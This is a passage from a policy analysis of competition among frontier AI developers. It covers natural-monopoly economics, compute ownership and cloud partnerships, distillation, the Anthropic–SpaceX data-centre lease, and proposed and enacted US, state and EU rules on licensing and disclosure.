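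All of this requires capital, and the amounts have risen quickly. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 and asked its investors not to fund its rivals. In February 2026 it raised $110 billion from investors including Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, and Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Some of the investors also sell chips or cloud services to the developers. *Antitrust enforcement can deflate the AI bubble before the public pays*, an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, argues that such deals bind promising developers to the companies they might otherwise displace and make it harder for independent developers to compete.

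Finally, a newcomer has to reach customers. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and Google and Microsoft can add AI to office software that people already use. Ramzanali and Wheeler point out in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026) that the leading developers also build, buy and invest in applications. A start-up that pays for access to a model may therefore have to compete with the model's owner.

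### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is an industry in which one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. If C is the cost of producing a quantity, and the total quantity Q is the sum of Q₁ and Q₂, the condition is:

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and serving all customers costs $5 billion, however many firms share the work. One firm would spend $6 billion. Two would spend $7 billion between them, because each has to train its own model, and four would spend $9 billion.

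Vipra and Korinek concluded in 2023 that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. Training is expensive and answering one more question is cheap, so average cost falls as a developer gains customers. They expected one or a few producers at the frontier, with intense competition among less capable models, and suggested that governments might have to regulate the leaders like public utilities.

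*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, takes a more formal approach. It sets out general criteria for a natural monopoly, adapts them to the way developers produce foundation models, and applies them to the existing market. It examines pre-trained models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini separately from the products that companies build on them. This division is sensible because most of the fixed cost is in the underlying model. Thousands of medical chatbots could compete even if only two companies supplied the models inside them.

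Goldstein and Salib object that a fixed cost is a barrier only if it is large compared with the market. They suggest that GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion to train and that serving ChatGPT's users costs perhaps $5 billion, and they put OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025 at more than $13 billion. On these numbers AI still fits the textbook definition of a natural monopoly, because one firm could serve those users for $6 billion, while two firms that each trained a model would spend $7 billion. But the extra $1 billion is small enough for a large market to support.

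Goldstein and Salib's argument is weakest on research spending. They acknowledge that frontier developers are losing a lot of money, which they attribute mainly to investment in research and growth. But if a company has to repeat that investment for every new model, it is part of the fixed cost of staying in the market, and including it would make the case for natural monopoly considerably stronger.

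In September 2023, GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, when Korinek and Vipra revised their study, sixteen developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on LMSYS, a ranking in which people compare two models' answers to the same request. The top models were also closely matched. OpenAI's best model had only a 55% chance of beating Google's and a 58% chance of beating Anthropic's, which ranked fourth. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in less than twenty months.

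Korinek and Vipra describe "fierce competition" in the revised version of their paper, but their view of the underlying costs changed much less. They still expect rising costs to reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. They now put more emphasis on market growth, and say it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

### How many firms can survive?

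A simple model of free entry shows how the cost of entry and the size of the market interact. Each of n identical firms earns (M/(n+1))² before paying a fixed cost F, where M is the size of the market. New firms enter as long as they expect to cover F.

| Market size (M) | Fixed cost (F) | Firms that can survive | What each would earn, before F, if one more entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 4 | 278 |
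| 100 | 1,600 | 1 | 1,111 |
| 200 | 1,600 | 4 | 1,111 |

In the first row, four firms each earn (100/5)², or 400, which exactly covers the fixed cost, F. A fifth firm would reduce each firm's earnings to 278, and all five would lose money. If F rises to 1,600, only one firm can survive. If M then doubles to 200, four firms can survive again, because each earns four times as much as in the first row. Any cost that every developer must pay regardless of size, including regulatory compliance, adds to F.

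The formula assumes fairly gentle competition, in which firms choose how much to sell and the price adjusts. If their products were identical and they kept undercutting each other, the price would fall to the cost of running the model, and even two equal firms could not recover their training costs. Korinek and Vipra thought the market of 2024 was close to this. Low prices and frequent new releases can be signs of a price war that ends with one or two developers, so they are not good evidence that many will survive. Differences between models give developers some protection, because a customer who prefers Claude's code or ChatGPT's mathematics may keep paying for it even when a cheaper model is available.

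The example also treats F as fixed, but developers largely choose it themselves. The economist John Sutton studied this problem in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), using evidence from food and drink companies. When a firm can win customers by spending more on advertising or research, a larger market gives every firm a reason to spend more. Fixed costs rise with the market, so growth may not bring in new firms. In the table, a market that grows from M = 100 to M = 200 still has only four firms if F rises from 400 to 1,600, and only three if rivals push F up to 2,500.

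Sutton's argument fits frontier AI well. Customers pay a premium for the best model, and each developer can try to build it by spending more on computing power and research. The argument applies less to buyers who want an adequate model at the lowest price, since extra quality does little to attract them. This may be why so many developers have entered the wider market while only three or four companies are at the frontier.

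### Entrants and exits

Several companies have overcome these barriers. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 and had far more money and computing power than any start-up, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and its Grok-2 model ranked third on the LMSYS leaderboard seventeen months later. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can compete with the leading developers.

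The Chinese developers are probably better evidence than xAI that entry can be cheap, since xAI had one of the world's richest people behind it. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, have all won business from American enterprises. But these companies have mostly caught up with models that others built first, and xAI is no longer among the leaders. So far, staying at the frontier has been much harder than catching up once.

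Goldstein and Salib expect followers to keep catching up. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. Returns to computing power also diminish, so a developer with a much smaller budget can build a model that is only slightly worse. They call it cheap to match the best model six months later, but at the rate they cite, a model that cost $1 billion would still cost about $600 million to match after six months, and $125 million after two years. The followers' larger savings must come from other sources, such as copying published methods or learning from the leader's outputs.

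Other start-ups gave up their independence. In March 2024, Microsoft hired Inflection AI's co-founders and most of its staff, and agreed to pay the company $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of frontier models was an important reason for all three deals.

Some economists see such deals as healthy. *In AI, bigger firms mean faster progress*, from the American think tank AEI, cites studies in which technologies spread more widely after a large company acquired them. The prospect of being bought also encourages start-ups to innovate. This is a reasonable defence if the goal is faster progress, but it does not address the loss of pluralism. When Microsoft absorbs a start-up's staff, their ideas may reach more customers, but one fewer company can make its own safety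 decisions.

### Learning from a rival's model

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's outputs, makes it cheaper to follow a leading developer. It saves much of the work of writing good training examples and finding out which kinds help. The outputs are also cheap. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens of GPT-4o output, so a billion tokens would have cost $10,000.

Early attempts to train models on a rival's outputs had mixed results. In 2023, Stanford researchers trained Alpaca, a small version of Meta's Llama, on ChatGPT's outputs. Alpaca seemed so capable that a leaked Google memo cited models like it as evidence that Google had no lasting advantage over open-source developers. Later research, which Vipra and Korinek cite, found that imitation models matched larger ones on general questions but lacked their breadth and depth. A developer that already has a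 strong model can probably gain much more from a rival's outputs than the Stanford researchers did.

Distillation has since become a diplomatic issue. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that an 8 September advisory from three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

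Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If the American official is right, the Chinese developers' position depends on continued access to their rivals' models, and the gap could widen again if American companies managed to block them. Developers cannot distil a model they cannot use, so followers will have less to learn from if other companies restrict access to their best systems, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Distillation therefore increases the number of adequate models more than the number of companies that can lead.

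### When AI does the research

Korinek and Vipra describe another advantage for leaders, which they call an intelligence feedback loop. A developer with better internal models can do research faster and so build its next model sooner. Google said in 2024 that AI was already producing more than a quarter of its new code. If a model could eventually improve itself without human help, its owner might pull so far ahead that nobody could compete.

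Two things could prevent this. Further progress may become harder as quickly as research tools improve, so the leader would have to make more effort just to keep its lead. Rivals can also use AI in their research, and if the leader sells its best models, they can buy nearly the same tools. Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could require developers to share research results and promptly give outsiders access to their most capable tools, but acknowledge that this could create safety risks.

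Automated research would also change which barriers matter. If AI could do much of the work of skilled researchers, they would be less scarce, which would help newcomers. But a company with more chips could run more AI researchers and test more of their ideas. On balance, automation seems likely to favour the leaders, especially if they keep their strongest models for internal use.

### Four possible markets

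*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, December 2026) bases four scenarios on two uncertainties: how interchangeable models will become and how much money it will take to build a competitive one.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Likely suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Many companies that catch up with the frontier |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | A few very large companies selling much the same thing |
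| Specialized Frontiers | No, at least in specialised fields | Low | Different leaders in different fields |
| Big AI | No | High | The largest technology companies |

Gahntz thinks that only Big AI would justify frontier developers' current valuations, and that suppliers of chips and computing power do well in all four scenarios. The market for adequate models already looks quite like Generic AI, while the frontier looks more like Big AI because the best models are expensive to build and customers pay extra for them.

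The scenario with the most companies is not necessarily the safest. Under Specialized Frontiers, a hospital whose medical model failed could not replace it with the leading engineering model. Brent Crude AI would have fewer suppliers, but their models would be easy to substitute for one another, so three of them might provide better backup than thirty specialists.

A financial crash could quickly reduce the number of suppliers. *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) warns that a bust like those in the railway industry could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The number of firms might be sensitive to such a shock. In the free-entry model with a fixed cost of 1,600, a fall in M from 200 to 150 reduces the number of firms that can survive from four to two. A developer owned by a profitable company such as Google could probably wait for the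 market to recover, while one that depends on investors might have to sell itself.

*Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, on Princeton University's CITP Blog, also considers consolidation after a bust and suggests that open-weight models could be a useful legacy of the boom. People who had downloaded the weights could keep using them after the developer went bankrupt, but someone else would have to pay for the next model.

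## Who controls the computing power that developers need?

Even a well-funded developer still has to find computing power, or compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity behind AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use to train and run GPT and Claude from other companies. Researchers usually count compute in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, based on how many calculations each type of chip can do per second. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. The conversion is rough, because a chip's real performance depends on the job.

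### Owners and users

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. By the same estimates, Google alone owned about a quarter, Meta roughly a tenth, and all Chinese companies together just over 5%.

If Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle had equal shares of the remaining 36%, the five companies' combined score on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be about 1,160, well below the American threshold of 1,800. But developers that need to rent computing power have less choice than this figure suggests, because Meta has no cloud business and Google keeps about half of its AI compute for itself.

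Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers were using in December 2025, regardless of who owned the chips. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX.

| Developer | Compute used (million H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
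| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

The ranges are wide because developers disclose little. OpenAI has published its total electrical capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI uses to estimate how many chips it has. For Anthropic, Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch widens the range for Anthropic because this estimate comes from a rival. Google and Meta do not publish how they divide their chips between frontier models and other uses, so DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI or much less.

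The shares among these five developers are 28%, 26%, 19%, 16% and 10%, which give an index of about 2,200, equivalent to 4.5 firms of equal size. Putting DeepMind at the top of its estimated range raises the index only to about 2,450. More importantly, the calculation leaves out Chinese developers, Mistral, and Amazon's and Microsoft's own models. It also treats rented chips like owned ones, although OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very few chips, account for 48% of the five developers' total.

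The figures are also a year old. SpaceX has since rented its Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, to Anthropic. If nothing else had changed, that deal would have raised the index to about 2,360.

### How much is left for everyone else?

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated in May that the five frontier developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, but data centres take time to install them. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the five developers' 6.1 million made up 38%. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running, and their share was just over half.

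Much of the remaining computing power is used for work that has little to do with chatbots. Meta and Google use large models to choose which posts, videos and advertisements to show people, which earns them a lot of money. Cloud companies also rent chips to smaller developers, to businesses that run open-weight models, and to researchers in fields such as biology and robotics.

This leaves the leaders room to grow faster than the industry as a whole, but not for long. Epoch gives an illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple what they have every year, while the world total triples. Their combined share then grows by a third each year:

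share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

The two companies' combined share of computing power doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world produces chips. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and the industry would have to more than double that spending every year for the two companies to keep quadrupling their compute. Epoch thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

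A rise in the leaders' share of computing power would hurt smaller developers first. Hourly chip rental prices had already risen about 30% in 2026 when Epoch wrote, and Epoch considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. A larger share for the leaders would also shrink the reserve of chips that could serve customers if a leading provider failed. Once the leaders could no longer increase their share, though, their growth would slow, and followers might have more time to catch up.

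### Further up the supply chain

All these companies depend on the same few suppliers. Akimitsu measured market concentration at each stage of production and found that it rises steeply towards the earliest stages.

| Layer | HHI | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 1,410 | Three companies with 63% |
| Chip design software | 2,030 | Three companies with 74% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
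| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | TSMC, with about 90% |
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | ASML |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor, and advanced packaging joins the two into a working unit. Leading-edge lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the smallest circuits. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than processors, limited the production of AI chips in 2025.

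The cloud index uses revenue from all cloud services, including ordinary storage and web hosting, so it is only a rough guide to AI compute. Akimitsu also reports that a single firm supplies 86% of AI chips, but that figure probably excludes most of the chips Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Epoch's estimates imply that Nvidia's share of all AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 was closer to two thirds.

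A monopoly this far up the chain could raise prices, but Akimitsu argues that an interruption is the greater danger. The effect of a price rise depends on how much of the final cost an input accounts for:

% change in product's cost ≈ input's share of cost × % change in input's price

If an input makes up 1% of a chip's cost, doubling its price raises the chip's cost by about 1%, but if nobody can get the input, nobody can make the chip. Gallium, a metal used in chipmaking, is an extreme case because it costs almost nothing per chip and China produces 99% of it.

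How quickly developers would feel a supplier's failure matters for pluralism. If ASML stopped shipping machines, chip factories could keep using the ones they had. If TSMC stopped packaging chips, existing data centres would still run every model now on sale, but no developer could expand much. Failures in these layers, which are the most concentrated, would therefore affect all developers, but slowly. The cloud layer has more suppliers, but a cloud company could stop a particular developer's models the same day by switching off the servers that run them.

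### Supplier, investor and rival

A cloud company may influence a developer in several ways. The best evidence comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which used its legal powers to obtain internal documents. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. All three cloud companies also develop their own models.

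By January 2025, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Anthropic had received $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google. Much of this money returned to the investors. Anthropic promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and $3 billion on Google's, which FTC staff call "circular spending". Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carried no voting rights, according to press reports, so the investments alone did not give them control.

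The contracts gave some cloud companies other kinds of influence. At least one partner was entitled to advance notice of important decisions. At least one developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold directly, which effectively prevented it from releasing a new model through its own API first. A term like that could get in the way of a cautious release, because a developer that is unsure about a model may want to run it for a few weeks on its own service, where it can watch for misuse, before another company starts selling it.

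The partners also learned a lot about the companies they competed with. One received a developer's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. At least one had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them, which is distillation with the developer's permission. One saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models became competitive.

The FTC published most of these findings without naming the companies, so it is hard to tell what each developer gave up. The staff also note that partners used their rights to varying degrees. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported publishing the facts but objected to a section on possible future harms, arguing that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry. This is a fair criticism of the predictions, but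 it does not affect the evidence about what the contracts contained.

Switching suppliers can be difficult even without restrictive contracts. Epoch estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up about half of Anthropic's electrical capacity at the end of 2025. A single Amazon campus in Indiana held the equivalent of 470,000 H100s, or around 40% of Anthropic's compute. No other company is likely to have that much idle capacity, and Anthropic would have to adapt software written for Trainium to run on different chips. Anthropic is still more flexible than OpenAI in one respect, because it also uses Nvidia's and Google's chips, while OpenAI rents from several clouds but relies mostly on Nvidia's chips.

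### OpenAI loosens its ties to Microsoft

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, but the companies have since relaxed the arrangement in stages. In late 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's cloud work, and OpenAI said it would spend $250 billion on Microsoft's Azure cloud (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

An amendment in April 2026 went much further. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will continue to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap, while Microsoft no longer pays a share to OpenAI. Microsoft remains a major shareholder, and new OpenAI products will normally appear on Azure first.

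OpenAI is therefore more independent than it was, although Microsoft still has a strong position. The licence has mixed effects on safety. In 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Microsoft had the rights, people, compute and data to carry on OpenAI's work if OpenAI disappeared. Customers might then keep their service if OpenAI failed. But Microsoft could also keep offering a model that OpenAI would prefer to withdraw, unless the contract prevents this.

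Amazon and Google now supply computing power to both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI signed with Google in 2025. Its $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon grew by another $100 billion, spread over eight years, in February 2026, when Amazon also promised OpenAI an investment of as much as $50 billion, index.vn reports. Each developer now depends less on any one cloud, but an outage or a decision at one supplier is more likely to affect both. Google is also a frontier developer, and these two customers are its main competitors.

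### Renting from a competitor

The clearest case of a developer depending on a rival is Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, two data centres in Memphis. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX share prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). Musk then described the deal as a 180-day lease, with 90 days' notice after that, and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* points out that the short term lets SpaceX take the capacity back if it needs more for Grok.

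Colossus 1 alone has a quarter as much compute as Anthropic was using in total at the end of 2025, and ninety days is very little time to replace it.

Musk also wrote that SpaceX could reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the contract includes such a term. A supplier that can shut down a dangerous system is in principle a useful safeguard, but Musk would be judging a competitor's conduct and could benefit commercially from finding it harmful. A court or an independent body would be a much better judge.

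SpaceX has good reasons to keep renting computing power to Anthropic and Google. It struggled to use Colossus 1 for its own work because of slow connections to its other data centres and a mixture of incompatible chips, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised by Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that by November SpaceX was getting more than half its income from renting compute to the two companies. Its dependence on that income gives it less freedom to use its power over them.

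Google owns more AI compute than anyone else, yet it agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for access to about 110,000 Nvidia chips. The contract allowed Google to cancel, after a one-month grace period, if SpaceX did not deliver the chips by 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026). If even Google has to rent from a competitor, a new developer will probably struggle to find large amounts of compute at a price it can afford.

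High rents may also persuade weaker developers to stop competing. Musk has warned that SpaceX might make more money from leasing its compute than from developing new AI, and he has given less priority to some of SpaceX's own projects, such as the image generator Grok Imagine. SpaceX is still training Grok 5, so it has not left the market. But any developer that owns chips and has fallen behind can now lease them out profitably instead of trying to catch up.

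### Would these developers exist without the deals?

The main defence of the partnerships is that OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly have reached the frontier without them. At least one company wrote, in internal documents provided to the FTC's investigators, that only a few developers could go beyond the best existing models and that deals with cloud companies were an important way to get enough compute. In 2020, Microsoft built OpenAI a supercomputer that Microsoft ranked among the five largest publicly known. Some partners also gave developers bigger discounts than they advertised, though other large customers may have privately negotiated similar terms.

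Renting computing power let OpenAI and Anthropic grow much faster than they could have by building their own data centres. OpenAI's compute increased about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Anthropic's rose from 209,000 H100 equivalents to 1.19 million in 2025 alone, according to Epoch's central estimates. Without outside capacity on this scale, the only American frontier developers might have been Google, Meta and perhaps Musk's company. Ferguson says AI may be the biggest challenge yet to the dominance of the large technology companies. Some of those companies have been financing the two start-ups.

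This is a strong argument for allowing such partnerships, but it does not justify every term in them. A cloud company can sell compute to a developer without learning the developer's weekly revenue or having a say in when it releases a model. OpenAI's experience suggests that a successful developer can negotiate its way out of an exclusive deal, although this took OpenAI seven years. Smaller developers, such as Inflection, Adept and Character.ai, had much less to bargain with.

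### Why concentration gives governments control

The features that make developers vulnerable also make compute convenient to regulate. Akimitsu cites 2024 work by Sastry and colleagues that identifies four of them. Compute is detectable, because large data centres need huge buildings and a lot of electricity. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would be enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Compute is also excludable, since a supplier can refuse to sell or rent a chip, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and measure what they can do. Finally, its supply chain is so concentrated that a government needs the cooperation of only a few companies.

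A government can act at different points in this chain. It can restrict exports of lithography machines or finished chips to limit how much compute a foreign country accumulates over several years. It could act faster by requiring cloud companies to report very large users or cut them off. The five hyperscalers, which own 71% of the world's AI compute, are all American and therefore subject to American law. Outsiders can only estimate how much compute each developer uses, often to within a factor of two, but a government could require the companies to hand over their records.

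Restrictions on selling advanced chips to China show how such controls can limit access to compute. Chinese companies' share of world compute had fallen to just over 5% by the end of 2025. After the United States tightened its rules on Nvidia's H20 chip, official exports paused, and Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China. The 5% excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also excludes smuggled chips, of which there may have been more than 100,000 in 2024, but Epoch does not think smuggling is large enough to close the gap in compute.

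Chinese developers have nevertheless released many competitive models, so limiting compute has not kept them out of the market. It may have kept them from leading it, but there could be other reasons, and distillation and other methods can partly make up for a shortage of compute. Controls also become less effective as training gets more efficient, so a compute limit that prevents a dangerous model today may allow an equally dangerous one in a few years.

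Other governments can use chokepoints too. China began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports of it to the United States in 2024. The price outside China then rose sharply. Competition authorities have little power over this part of the chain. As Akimitsu points out, they can review a partnership between a cloud company and a developer, but cannot create a competitor to ASML or order a foreign state to refine more metal.

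This creates a trade-off for supporters of pluralism. If hundreds of companies owned large data centres, no supplier could easily shut down a developer, but a government would also find it harder to detect or stop a dangerous training run. With five main owners, a safety rule could reach most developers quickly, but so could an order from a government that wanted to control or silence them. Having several developers would offer little protection against such an order, because most of them rely on the same suppliers.

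## Would licensing reduce the number of developers?

Governments can also control entry directly by requiring developers to get a license before they train or release an advanced model. Supporters want licensing to keep out careless companies, while critics expect it to exclude nearly everyone except the current leaders.

### How a licence would work

Most licensing designs set a threshold, usually based on the number of calculations used in training, so that ordinary models need no permission. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold applies to a regulator, describes the model and its safeguards, and lets the regulator or an approved outsider test it. The regulator can then approve the model, refuse it or attach conditions, such as keeping the weights private or watching for misuse.

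If a developer needs a licence to train a model, a refusal comes before it has spent much money, but the regulator has no finished model to test. If it needs a licence to release the model, the regulator has better evidence, but a refusal could cost the developer its whole investment. Suppose training costs $1 billion and an approved model would earn $1.4 billion. The developer breaks even on average only if its chance of approval is at least 1/1.4, or about 71%. Investors may believe that a company with ten approved models has that chance, but not that a company with none does.

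Delays also hurt developers, because rivals usually overtake a model within months. A start-up with $300 million that spends $50 million a month would use up half its money during a three-month review, while Google could cover its expenses during the wait with profits from its other businesses.

Rules milder than licensing let the developer decide whether to release a model. Registration lets the government know who is building advanced models. Disclosure rules require developers to publish their safety plans and test results, or to report accidents. Liability makes developers pay for harm after it happens, but it has less effect on small companies, since a company that owns only $100 million cannot pay $1 billion in damages. Under all of these rules, somebody else has to show that the developer did something wrong, whereas a licence requires the developer to show that its model is safe enough.

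### Three bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act is mainly a disclosure law. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) applies to any developer that has trained a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its duties increase in three steps:

- Every covered developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years must also register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
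- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) to assess its safety work continuously.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, puts roughly five companies in the top tier.

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would not need permission to release a model, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and the Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer challenged it.

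The bill does license the IVOs, which must be independent of the AI industry and can lose their licence if a model they verified turns out to be too dangerous. This gives them a good reason to be strict. It could also create a bottleneck, because several leading developers might share an IVO that loses its licence and all need a replacement at once.

Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with two other proposals. The revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards, but unlike the July text, it leaves stronger state laws in place.

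Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service reported on 3 December, is a true licensing law because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous one. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The draft would also impose civil penalties and let states adopt stricter rules, according to the announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

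The SAFE draft would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve. A limit that applied only to the leading developers might preserve pluralism by giving others time to catch up. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the Trump administration's steps since Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April amount to a de facto licensing system, although an executive order of 2 June expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. In August, five Democratic senators complained in a letter published by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) that federal oversight of frontier models was unpredictable and its standards opaque. Informal approval is probably worse for newcomers than a licence with published criteria, since established companies are more likely to know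 what officials want.

A 2025 bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would go further, barring the release of an advanced system until it met safety criteria under a Department of Energy programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that the bill leaves open nationalisation as a way to manage superintelligence, which could end pluralism.

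### Rules that already exist

California, New York and the European Union have chosen disclosure over licensing. Illinois has passed a similar law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report when it releases the model. If the developer's yearly revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses similar thresholds and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both states use the revenue test only to define "large" frontier developers, so a small company that trains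 a very large model still has some duties.

SB 53 may also help newcomers. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Sen. Scott Wiener, describes the law's plan for a public computing cluster, which could give researchers and small companies some of the compute they struggle to rent.

The EU's AI Act applies to much smaller models. Since August 2025, companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's guidelines generally apply these duties to models trained with more than 10²³ operations. Above 10²⁵, the law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, and its developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, secure it and report serious incidents. The developer can contest this classification. The Commission can order a model off the market, but developers do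 not need its approval to release one.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who it covers | Main requirement | Relief for small developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Proposed, since revised | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Disclosure, with audits and IVOs for larger developers | Fewer duties |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Advanced models | Approval before release | Depends on what counts as advanced |
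| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier models | Government tests and standards | Depends on what counts as frontier |
| EU AI Act | In force | General-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation, and safety tests for the largest models | No general exemption, but some relief for open models |
| California SB 53 | In force | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Disclosure | Fewer duties below $500 million in yearly revenue |
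| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Disclosure | Fewer duties below $500 million in yearly revenue |

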